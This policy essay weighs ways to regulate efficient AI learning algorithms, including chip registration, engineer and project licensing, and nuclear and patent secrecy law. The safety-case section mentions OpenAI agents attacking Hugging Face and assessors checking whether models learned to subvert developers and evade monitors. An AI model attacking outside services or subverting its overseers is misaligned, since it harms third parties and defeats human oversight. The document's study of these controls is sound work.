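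Genetic information is becoming easier to turn into physical material. A laboratory can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA instead of obtaining a sample, so the select agent rules also cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But the rules apply only to whole genomes, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, so someone could acquire shorter pieces without registering. Anyone building a virus still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill, which gives regulators other things to control, whereas a learning algorithm needs only a computer.

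### What an AI regulator could count

Advanced chips are the most promising counterpart to pathogens or nuclear fuel, because only a few companies can make them. They are also easier to track than bacteria in one respect. A laboratory may never notice the theft of a drop of anthrax, which is enough to grow more, but a chip does not multiply and its owner can see that it is missing. A government could require owners to register their chips, report sales and losses, and admit inspectors, much as registered laboratories do.

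Better algorithms make it harder to regulate AI through chips because they reduce the number a project needs. Suppose a dangerous model requires 10^24 FLOP and its developer is willing to train it for 90 days. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, the developer would need about 130 H100 chips. A tenfold gain in efficiency would reduce this to 13, and a hundredfold gain to one or two. A law requiring registration of every cluster of more than 16 chips would cover the original project but neither of the more efficient ones.

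Nuclear engineers cannot reduce their requirements in this way. Good designs use less fuel, but physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a chain reaction. There must be some minimum for computation too, but nobody knows what it is, and judging by the human brain, it may be far below what current methods use. The research that a licence would control also lowers the amount of computation needed.

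The regulator could respond by registering smaller clusters, but it would then have far more of them to inspect. The Select Agent Program made 196 inspections in 2024 for 230 institutions, or about 0.85 per institution. If a lower threshold covered 20,000 organisations, the same rate would mean about 17,000 inspections a year. An inspector can infer much less about an organisation's work from its chips than from a stock of plague bacteria, and most of the organisations inspected would be using their chips to make films, forecast the weather or run chatbots.

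A narrower system would register only the clusters that developers use to experiment with learning algorithms. Their owners would list the staff and research objectives, apply to amend the registration when the objectives changed, and log each training run. A registered cluster would be the closest equivalent to a select agent laboratory, and large AI companies could probably comply because they already keep detailed records of their experiments. The system would be most useful if researchers usually need large tests to tell whether a promising idea works, as experience at OpenAI suggests.

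A permit tied to a registered cluster would be much less useful if researchers could recognise an important algorithm in a small test. A single H100 could train the larger model from the original transformer paper in six to seven hours. A researcher could rent that chip from a cloud company for an afternoon and never use a registered cluster. As algorithms become more efficient, a small test can also produce a more capable model, so less of the important work needs a large cluster.

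Regulators could also try to control code. AI companies keep their training programs in repositories, databases that store every version of a program and record who changed it. The law could require companies to register the repositories that contain their best algorithms, limit access to approved staff, and log each copy, as laboratories log each transfer of a pathogen. These rules would apply to an algorithm regardless of how much compute it needed. But copying a program leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal an unlogged copy. Someone who understood the algorithm could also rewrite it from memory.

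At present, the scale of training offers some protection against code theft. Much of the code at a leading company coordinates thousands of chips and deals with their failures, and a thief without a similar data centre could do little with it. An algorithm that trained a powerful model on one machine would need none of this code. It might be short enough to memorise, and anyone with a suitable computer could run it. Controls on code would therefore be weakest when controls on chips and clusters were also weakest, so a regulator could not rely on them as a backup.

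## Licences for people and for individual projects

A permit system for large clusters would not apply to a scientist who tests a new learning algorithm on one rented chip. A regulator could still control the work by licensing the scientist, as governments license doctors, or by requiring approval for each project. Britain already requires project approval for research on human embryos and animals, and its experience shows what applicants must do and how often regulators reject applications.

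### Licensing AI engineers

People entering a licensed profession must complete approved training and pass examinations. They owe their clients a duty of care, and a disciplinary body can end their right to practise if they breach it. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes such a system for AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and their training would have to include safety and ethics. A federal board of practitioners and members of the public would set the rules. Disciplinary tribunals could fine engineers, require further training, restrict their work, or revoke their licences. An article in Lawfare describes this kind of system as self-governance with the force of law.

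People harmed by careless engineering could also sue for malpractice. A court would judge the engineer by the accepted practice of the profession, not by a jury's own idea of reasonable care. This standard would also protect careful engineers, including those who hold a respectable minority view. Sharma bases her rule for teamwork on the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. A professional committee held the engineer who had approved the design with his seal responsible for all of it, including the parts he had left to others. Under Sharma's rule, the person who gave final approval to an AI product would be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

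Sharma's leading example of bad engineering is the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools, and judged none ready for patients. A professional licence suits failures like these because experts broadly agree on what the developers should have done. With a highly efficient learning algorithm, the danger would come from excellent work, so a tribunal that looks for poor work would find nothing to punish.

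Sharma would not require licences for research laboratories or open-source communities. She compares their members to doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory, which does not count as practising medicine. So the three researchers at the start-up could probably discover their learning rule without a licence and would need one only to build a product for sale.

Lawmakers could drop that exemption. A personal licence could then require training in recognising and reporting dangerous results, and a records check like the one for select agents. The licence might also help an employee whose manager wanted to hide such a result. Sharma expects licensed engineers to find it easier to refuse improper orders, since they could say that obeying would end their careers.

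### The software engineering examination

The United States has already tried to license software engineers. NCEES, the council that runs the country's engineering licence examinations, first offered a software engineering examination in 2013. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and 19 registered for the next sitting, in April 2018. The council must review any examination that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. It ended the software engineering examination after April 2019.

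Other specialised examinations drew more candidates. In April 2017 software engineering had 15 first-time candidates and chemical engineering had 317, according to NSPE (2018), the professional society for licensed engineers. Tim Miller, who directed the council's examinations, told the society that it is hard to get people to take a test if licensing boards do not regulate the profession. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, also blames the general engineering examination that candidates first had to pass, because many competent software engineers had not studied the subjects in it.

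This voluntary scheme failed because most programmers could work without the qualification. A compulsory examination would attract candidates, but the examiners would still have to decide what an AI researcher must know. People come to learning algorithms from mathematics, physics and neuroscience, and the person who works out how the brain learns might never have taken a course in AI.

### What licensing does to entry and quality

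Economists have firmer evidence on how licensing affects entry to an occupation than on how it affects the quality of work. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of US state borders and estimated in 2019 that licensing an occupation reduces its labour supply by 17 to 27 percent. When American states and cities began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, maternal deaths appear to have fallen by roughly 7 percent, but researchers have found no clear improvement in quality in many other occupations.

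Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and some of the requirements are hard to defend. Sharma cites a finding that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. But she argues that critics of licensing rely too much on extreme cases, and that even the harshest critics accept it where customers cannot judge quality.

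In most occupations, a smaller workforce is a drawback of licensing. Supporters of a research licence might see it as a benefit, because fewer people would be looking for efficient algorithms. But if the licence covered everyone who studies how neural networks learn, it would also discourage safety researchers, perhaps more than others, because they often have less funding.

### Embryo research and the test of necessity

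Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody in Britain may do research on a human embryo without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Unlicensed research is punishable by up to two years in prison. The HFEA can license a project only if it appears necessary or desirable for a purpose on a statutory list, which includes understanding serious disease, infertility and miscarriage. The project must also require the use of embryos. A licence lasts three years at most.

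HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* describes the process. Outside scientists check that the project meets the legal requirements and that it needs human embryos, in the number and types requested, to achieve its aims. If they are satisfied, inspectors visit the laboratory, and then a committee decides. The fee is £500 to £750. The HFEA aims to process most applications within four months, and the committee considers applications only every other month. In an earlier account, HFEA (2011) explained that a member of the public chaired the committee so that scientists' interests would not unduly influence it, and that the committee followed a published decision tree.

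The committee can examine a project closely, as it did in January 2016 when it considered an application from Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute to renew a stem-cell licence dating from 2005 and add gene editing to it. HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes 14 January 2016* (2016) list emails from the day before the meeting that clarified the background, and further comments from a peer reviewer who had read the applicant's response. HFEA approved the renewal but required her to get research ethics approval before editing any embryos.

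Few projects need this much attention. Hansard (1994), the record of parliamentary debates, lists 44 projects that the HFEA licensed in its first two and a half years. Refusals are harder to count, partly because applicants can revise or withdraw a proposal before the committee decides.

The law also bars researchers from keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and no licence can override this limit. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending it to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, but that would require a change in the law. The limit is simple to enforce because everyone agrees on how to count days. Training compute would be as easy to count, but a limit on it would become less effective as algorithms improved.

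### Animal research and its three licences

Under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, an experiment is lawful only if three licences are in place. The scientist needs a personal licence, which depends on training. The work needs a project licence, which lasts up to five years, and the building needs an establishment licence.

The Act's trigger is unusually clear. It applies to scientific procedures on protected animals that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that of a skilled needle insertion, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Animal research statistics for Great Britain, 2024*. Scientists can usually tell before starting whether a procedure will reach that level, which they could not usually do with a trigger based on measured efficiency.

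To get a project licence, applicants must show that they cannot reach their aim without animals, will use as few as possible, and will keep suffering to a minimum. Officials then weigh the likely harm against the likely benefit. By law, they must decide within 40 working days of receiving a complete application, but can take up to 15 more days for complex cases. The Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* states that it is critical for the public to be confident that the use of animals is fully justified.

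Officials almost never refuse an application. According to a minister's answer in the records of UK Parliament (2025), they refused one between the start of 2021 and the start of 2025. Another answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2025), gives figures of 472 approvals in 2024 and 12 inspectors. If the other three years were similar, officials refused about one application in 1,900.

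The low refusal rate could mean that the system approves nearly anything, or that weak proposals drop out earlier. An ethics body at the applicant's own institution examines each project first, and inspectors can ask for changes before a formal decision. The refusal rate does not measure how much these steps improve projects. The system also does not prevent every breach. Cruelty Free International's *Over 22,000 animals suffer in UK laboratory law breaches* takes its headline figure from the regulator's report for 2024, a year in which laboratories used about 2.55 million animals that had not been used before. The campaign group also reports that active project licences rose by 24 percent that year.

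### An AI laboratory applies for three licences

The three-part system would transfer to AI fairly naturally.

| Licence | In animal research | In an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Training and competence | Training in containment and reporting; a records check |
| Project | A permitted purpose, no alternative, and limited harm | A permitted purpose, a compute limit, and a result at which work must stop |
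| Establishment | Suitable buildings and named staff, including a vet | Isolated computers, secure logs, and a named person responsible |

Suppose the start-up applies in January, before its three researchers have found their learning rule. For the establishment licence, it installs a computer with no internet connection and a log of training runs that staff cannot alter. It also names one director who will answer for any breach. The HFEA has consulted on whether to let clinics share a similar role among deputies. PET (2023), a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, noted the counter-argument that one accountable individual is a useful check as large groups buy up clinics, and that spreading the duty might be too convenient for those groups. An AI company with thousands of employees would also be tempted to spread the duty.

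The three researchers take a short course and apply for personal licences. AI agents might run many of the experiments, but people would hold the licences and bear the responsibility.

The project application is harder to write. The team wants to test about fifty learning rules on small language models, using no more than 10^21 FLOP in total. The project's stated purpose is to make language models cheaper to train. A reviewer who applied the necessity test from embryo research would ask whether the team could reach that goal with known methods, such as distillation. The reviewer would also have to understand the proposed rules, and the people best able to do that probably work for competitors.

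If the regulator takes four months, as the HFEA aims to, the start-up gets its answer in May. One H100 chip could then do all the computing in about twelve days. During the four months, ordinary algorithms would have become about 1.4 times as efficient if their efficiency triples each year, and more than twice as efficient if it grows tenfold. A competitor abroad might also have published the start-up's best idea by then.

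In June one of the rules turns out to need a tenth of the usual compute. The licence requires the team to stop at any efficiency gain above fivefold and report it within 24 hours. The regulator can approve a larger test, restrict what the team may publish, or end the project. By then three people know the method and it is stored on one computer. It would be better contained than in an unlicensed laboratory, but the researchers would still know it even if the project ended.

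The start-up would also have to apply to renew its licence. Three years would be too long for a licence with a fixed compute limit. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10^21 FLOP would do what 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP had done at the start, and the MIRI draft would not allow that much compute without approval. Annual renewal, with a review of the project's findings, would let the regulator lower the limit.

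Britain's animal inspectors handled about 39 approvals each in 2024. At that rate, a regulator that received 10,000 applications for AI projects a year would need about 250 inspectors who understand new learning algorithms, and AI companies would want to hire the same people.

### What the applicant would have to prove

There is no good precedent for showing that a project on learning algorithms is safe enough to approve. In embryo and animal research, the harm that the law tries to limit happens during the experiment, and reviewers can estimate it from the plan, for example from how many embryos the scientists will use or how much an operation is likely to hurt. A project on learning algorithms may do no harm while it is running. The danger depends on what the algorithm turns out to be able to do and who learns about it.

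No agreed test can show that a new general learning algorithm is safe, because its users could use it for any purpose, as Howard argued about models. Most decisions would therefore depend on who bore the burden of proof. If applicants had to prove that their algorithm could never contribute to a dangerous system, almost none could, and the licence would amount to a ban. If the regulator had to prove danger, it would probably refuse applications about as often as Britain's animal regulator does.

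A more realistic approach would ask applicants to show only that the experiment was safe. The start-up could state how much compute it would use, how it would isolate its models, who could see the code and when work would stop, and an inspector could check all of this. If dangerous systems need far more than 10^21 FLOP, the compute limit alone would prevent most bad outcomes during the experiment, but it might not if Byrnes is right about brain-like algorithms.

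### Safety cases before training

AI companies have begun to use safety cases to address a similar problem with large models. Aguirre would also accept safety cases as a way to avoid strict liability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace these structured arguments to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts design and training as development.

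OpenAI applied the idea to training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

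卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's training safety guidelines. The safety case covers how developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. Someone outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a serious alert in time, and OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case.

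A licensing authority could copy much of this. The dissenting report would be especially useful for new algorithms, because somebody would be paid to imagine how the experiment might go wrong. The weakness of OpenAI's version is that the reviewers work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, reported that the company had introduced safety cases, required a safety review before each new stage, and was releasing models more slowly as a result.

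OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside research organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. These claims are specific enough for outsiders to look for evidence against them, and a licence applicant could make similar ones.

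The assessors have less access than a government inspector would want, and they have to negotiate for it, which an inspector with legal powers would not need to do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

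The companies still do not agree on what counts as proof. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has argued that international standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a later proposal that developers show their safeguards work before crossing agreed capability levels. The proposal did not settle where the first level should be or how a developer would pass the check.

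All of this concerns very large models. A developer can base the safety case for a frontier training run on earlier versions of the model, months of monitoring and the work of specialist staff. The start-up would have a new idea, one computer and no earlier model for comparison.

### Whether licences would protect large companies

A licence costs a small organisation proportionately more. If compliance cost $300,000 a year, it would take 10 percent of a start-up's $3 million budget but 0.03 percent of a large developer's $1 billion budget. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluations required before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI already carries out such evaluations, so it would have less to change than a newcomer. This is a good reason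 not to let the largest companies write the licensing test, though it does not prove that OpenAI's motive is commercial.

Sharma thinks licensing people would protect incumbents less than licensing companies or models would. An engineer could take a personal licence to a new company and use it to reassure investors. A project licence lacks this advantage because it covers one piece of work in one place.

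Professions can also use licences to keep competitors out. Sharma acknowledges that doctors have done this through their control of licensing boards, and that underfunded boards have disciplined bad doctors too rarely. She would give the AI board enough funding and let practising AI engineers hold no more than half its seats. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, could act against a board that excluded newcomers without good reason, and could take over discipline if engineers were reluctant to punish their colleagues.

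Regulators could also reduce the burden on applicants by keeping fees low, as the HFEA does, and publishing model applications for common kinds of experiment. Exempting small companies, as regulators often do, would defeat the purpose here, because the main reason for licensing research is that a small team might make the discovery. A public laboratory with isolated computers would be better. The three researchers could work under its establishment licence instead of building a secure site of their own, if they were willing to let its staff see their idea.

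## Keeping ideas secret by law: born-secret nuclear data and patent secrecy orders

An order to stop testing the learning rule would not prevent the three researchers at the start-up from telling others about it. Two American laws can require private people to keep their ideas secret. The Atomic Energy Act applies to nuclear information as soon as anyone produces it. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials forbid patent applicants to disclose their inventions.

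### What Restricted Data covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, and a new act in 1954 gave it roughly its present form. The category covers "all data" on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that officials have removed from the category.

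The definition applies no matter who produced the data, including private companies and university scientists. Normally an official must decide to classify information, and can do so only if the government owns or controls it. Nuclear data needs no such decision, as Mark and Scher point out, and stays secret until an official releases it. People therefore call it "born secret", although the phrase is not in the act.

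The original Senate bill gave scientists much more freedom. In February 1946, while Congress was debating it, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Members who feared the theft of atomic secrets toughened the bill and changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The historian of science Alex Wellerstein shows in *Restricted Data* (2021) that officials, scientists and journalists kept renegotiating what nuclear secrecy should cover. The government had published an official history of the bomb project, the Smyth Report, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Its editors could include information that readers needed to understand the project, that scientists already knew or could work out, or that didn't matter for making bombs.

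By 1954 Congress wanted companies to build nuclear power stations, so the new act let officials share Restricted Data with industry. It also made release easier by requiring officials to find only that a disclosure would pose no "undue risk", rather than that it would do no harm to national defence. The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, keeps a public list of what it has declassified. Mark and Scher's reasons for release include promoting civilian nuclear power and verifying arms-control treaties.

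Someone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for ten years, or for life if they intended either result. Prosecutors seldom use these provisions. Mark and Scher explain that a trial can force the government to reveal more secrets, so officials often prefer to discipline the person who leaked. Prosecutors may also charge under another law. In 2008 they brought espionage charges against Ben-Ami Kadish, a former engineer at an Army arsenal who had passed nuclear weapons data to Israel.

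In 2021, prosecutors used the Atomic Energy Act against Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, and his wife after the couple tried to sell designs for submarine reactors. Both received long prison sentences. But Toebbe had taken the information from his employer, so his case offers little guidance on how a court would treat someone who had worked out a secret independently.

### Private laser research

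The rule began to affect private companies when they started using lasers in nuclear research. One of Wellerstein's examples is KMS Industries, a Michigan company that hoped to produce energy by using lasers to fuse hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, thought the company's ideas were too close to the design of a hydrogen bomb and at first told it to stop. In 1971 the commission let KMS continue under security rules and at the company's own expense. Three years later KMS reported the first fusion reactions from a fuel pellet compressed by lasers.

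A second case concerns uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. The Australian company Silex Systems developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that certain "privately generated" information about a new enrichment process was Restricted Data. This appears to be the only public notice of its kind. The company kept developing the process with American partners. In 2012 the NRC licensed a plant in North Carolina that would have used it, but nobody built the plant.

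In both cases the secrecy rules restricted who could learn about the work, but the work continued. The rules also applied to companies that had good reason to cooperate. A company that wants to sell an industrial process loses little by keeping the details secret, and it needs the government's permission to build a plant anyway. Academics who study learning algorithms, by contrast, depend on publication for their careers and may need only a grant from the government.

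### The Progressive case

The government made its best-known attempt to enforce the rule against an outsider in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had spent six months working out the principles of the hydrogen bomb for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine with about 40,000 readers. He had an economics degree, had taken five undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. He read public sources and toured weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission. He wanted to show that secrecy kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons without providing much security.

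A draft reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who for years had challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb. He asked the magazine not to publish the article and, when the editors refused, sent the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors later submitted a final draft to the department. Officials asked them to withhold it, and they declined. The government sued in March.

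The judge, Robert Warren, had to decide from written statements by experts who contradicted each other. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government, writing that the article described essential features of the bomb that nobody had published. A physicist at a government laboratory replied in support of the magazine that any competent physicist could derive them from an encyclopaedia article. The editors refused security clearances because they would have had to promise not to publish what they learned. Their lawyers accepted clearances but could not tell the editors everything they heard in the closed hearings.

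In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on publication. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires advanced industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build a bomb sooner. He saw a "disparity of risk" between wrongly stopping the magazine, which would seriously infringe the freedom of the press but which a later court could correct, and wrongly allowing publication, which could lead to nuclear war.

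Warren also ruled that the act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covered a magazine article. A column in the New York Law Journal questions this because national security laws usually distinguish communicating from publishing. The government had lost a similar argument in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the ban, arguing that the secret was already out. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified it and a similar report by mistake. Warren acknowledged in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (June 1979) that one of the reports contained all three of the bomb's key concepts. He could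 not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them. But he kept the ban in place, holding that the government's mistake had not put the reports in the public domain and that other published accounts were too vague or speculative to matter.

By then the lawsuit itself had revealed a good deal. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's statements in court had confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right, which nobody could have learned from public sources. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter describing a design he had worked out without seeing Morland's. The government obtained an order to stop a student newspaper in California from printing the letter, but the *Madison Press Connection* in Wisconsin published it on 16 September.

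The government then dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, because the ban no longer served a purpose. As a result, no higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule can stop a private citizen from publishing original work. Morland's article appeared in November, and the next year the Justice Department announced it would not prosecute anyone.

A lawsuit over a learning algorithm could do similar damage. Small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, so competitors would value knowing which ideas government experts take seriously. They would find this out if they learned of a secrecy order against the three researchers.

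### How a patent becomes secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a system the government had used in both world wars. Patent Office staff screen every application against the defence agencies' list of sensitive technologies and send possible matches to the agencies for an opinion. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The Patent Office then neither publishes the application nor grants a patent, and the inventor may not describe the invention to anyone who did not already know about it. Some orders include permits, for example to apply for patents in certain friendly countries.

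A secrecy order lasts for a year, but agencies can renew it repeatedly, and in wartime or a national emergency it can stay in force without annual renewal. The Patent Office granted one patent on a cipher device in 2000, 64 years after the inventor applied. Inventors can appeal an order to the Secretary of Commerce. They can also claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, which may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and sue for the rest. But losses are hard to prove, because an inventor who cannot show the invention to customers has little evidence that anyone would have bought it.

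A person who deliberately breaks a secrecy order can go to prison for up to two years and pay a fine of up to $10,000. The Patent Office can also treat the invention as abandoned, so the inventor loses the right to a patent. Inventors generally need permission to apply abroad during the first six months after filing, which gives the agencies time to review the application.

The agencies do not publish the current list of technologies, but a 1971 version has become public. It marked solar cells for review if they converted more than 20% of sunlight into electricity. This is a rare example of a secrecy rule triggered by efficiency. It also shows how such a rule can become outdated, because ordinary rooftop panels now exceed 20%.

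The main gap for AI is that the act covers only people who apply for patents. The start-up's researchers could post their learning rule online without the Patent Office screening it. A company that kept the method as a trade secret would not have to tell the government about it either.

### How many inventions are secret

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to Patent Office figures compiled by Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The table combines these figures with earlier ones from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2017* (2017) and *Invention Secrecy 2018*. The federation, founded by scientists from the wartime bomb project, has tracked these orders for years. "Private inventors" are people who are neither government employees nor contractors and whose inventions the government has no property interest in. Officials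 call secrecy orders on these inventions "John Doe" orders.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 | 30% |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 | 51% |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 | 48% |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 | 20% |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 | 0% |

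New secrecy orders almost tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of them, the Air Force 113, and the Department of Energy only one. The number imposed on private inventors fell from 29 to 1 and then rose to 25, which may reflect changes in how officials record the orders as well as in what people invent. The only 2025 figures found for this report come from a speaker in a video, *Your patent sucks*, who says that 6,543 orders were in force and that 18 new ones were imposed on private inventors.

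Few patent applications lead to secrecy orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number of orders at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, and cites a former Commissioner for Patents who said that only a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees work on secrecy. The figure of 50 is close to the counts for 2020 and 2021 but far below the count for 2024, when about one application in 1,700 led to an order. Screening takes few staff because inventors bring their ideas to the government and describe them in detail, as a patent requires. An agency that had to find important algorithms in research papers and private code would have a much harder job.

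*Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (Federation of American Scientists, 2007) reported that no court challenge to a secrecy order on a private inventor had succeeded. Few inventors have gone to court, and officials can lift an order that attracts too much attention, as they did in 1978.

### The orders of 1978

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent a cipher device developed with a government research grant. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had applied to patent the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler for keeping radio and telephone calls private. In April 1978 both applications received secrecy orders at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

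The inventors went to the press, and the head of Davida's university protested. Officials lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Bobby Inman, the agency's director, later called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because it covered ideas already in print. He defended the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to enforce a limit that others had already passed.

Both inventors worked in a field where public research was catching up with secret research. Two years earlier, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. An NSA reviewer with access to classified work could easily recognise that a device would be useful to the agency's opponents, but might not know how much of it outsiders had already worked out. Officials reviewing AI research would have less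 of an advantage, because private companies do most of the leading work.

### What secrecy did to later invention

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office placed them on more than 11,000 patent applications, many in radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). Officials lifted nearly all of them soon after the war, so he could identify the hidden inventions. He compared these inventions, and the companies behind them, with inventions and companies that had not received orders.

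Gross found that secrecy reduced and delayed later inventions that built on the hidden ones, and made it harder to turn inventions into products. Companies that received orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. The orders also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as the government intended.

Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri studied the 1951 Act in *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2024). They matched patents that had been under secrecy orders with similar patents that had not, and measured follow-on work by counting citations and comparing the wording of later patents. The secret inventions led to much less follow-on work, and the gap remained after officials lifted the orders.

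Economists usually count such losses against secrecy, but someone who wants to slow progress in algorithms would welcome them. On this evidence, secrecy can hide a finished idea and also deprive other researchers of something to build on. Both studies have limits. Officials do not choose at random which inventions to hide, and those inventions may differ from the matched ones in ways that patent records do not show. The later study cannot include orders still in force, which probably protect the most sensitive work. During the war, inventors had a patriotic reason to comply and could expect the orders to end with the fighting. AI researchers who disagreed with an indefinite order might behave differently.

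### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher suggest that the United States could classify dangerous AI research on the model of nuclear secrecy. Congress would authorize an agency to classify research, including work done outside government, and people who published classified work would face penalties like those for leaking other classified information. A separate approval system would cover the training and release of models. Mark and Scher do not say that governments should prioritize these policies, and MIRI describes the paper as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

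No agency has this authority now. Even if Congress granted it, defining what was secret could take a long time under the normal rulemaking procedure. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more, for a total of up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of these steps.

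A born-secret rule would be faster because it would apply to new discoveries automatically. Suppose Congress classified all data on learning algorithms that need less than a fifth of the usual training compute. The start-up's notes would become classified as soon as the tenfold result came in, perhaps before the team realised they were secret. The team might then break the law by emailing the result to an investor or asking an outside lawyer what to do. The law would have to protect people who had not recognised a discovery, as well as those who reported one promptly.

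The nuclear model also depended on the government controlling most of the important knowledge from the start. Government laboratories had designed the bomb, and their staff had security clearances. The basic physics was already public, but some scientists began to withhold results early in the war. Mark and Scher cite the decision in 1940 not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. Because the result was a single number, a few people could keep it secret. German scientists got the measurement wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much this mistake mattered.

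In AI, anyone can read about the transformer and thousands of later improvements. A classification law could not make this knowledge secret again, so it would have to cover new advances, many of which combine or adjust published ideas. The government argued in the *Progressive* case that certain combinations of public facts could be secret. If officials applied that principle to AI, a researcher could produce a secret by combining three published methods, without ever having seen classified information, and others could independently do the same.

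Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. Suppose 200 people at an AI company know a secret training method and 15% of them leave each year. About 30 will have left after one year and 77 after three. A confidentiality agreement can forbid them to describe the method, but they will still know which approaches failed and which are worth trying. A new employer would benefit from that knowledge without asking for any secret. California law makes it hard for companies to stop staff from joining a competitor. Nuclear weapons designers, by contrast, had few other employers who could use what they knew.

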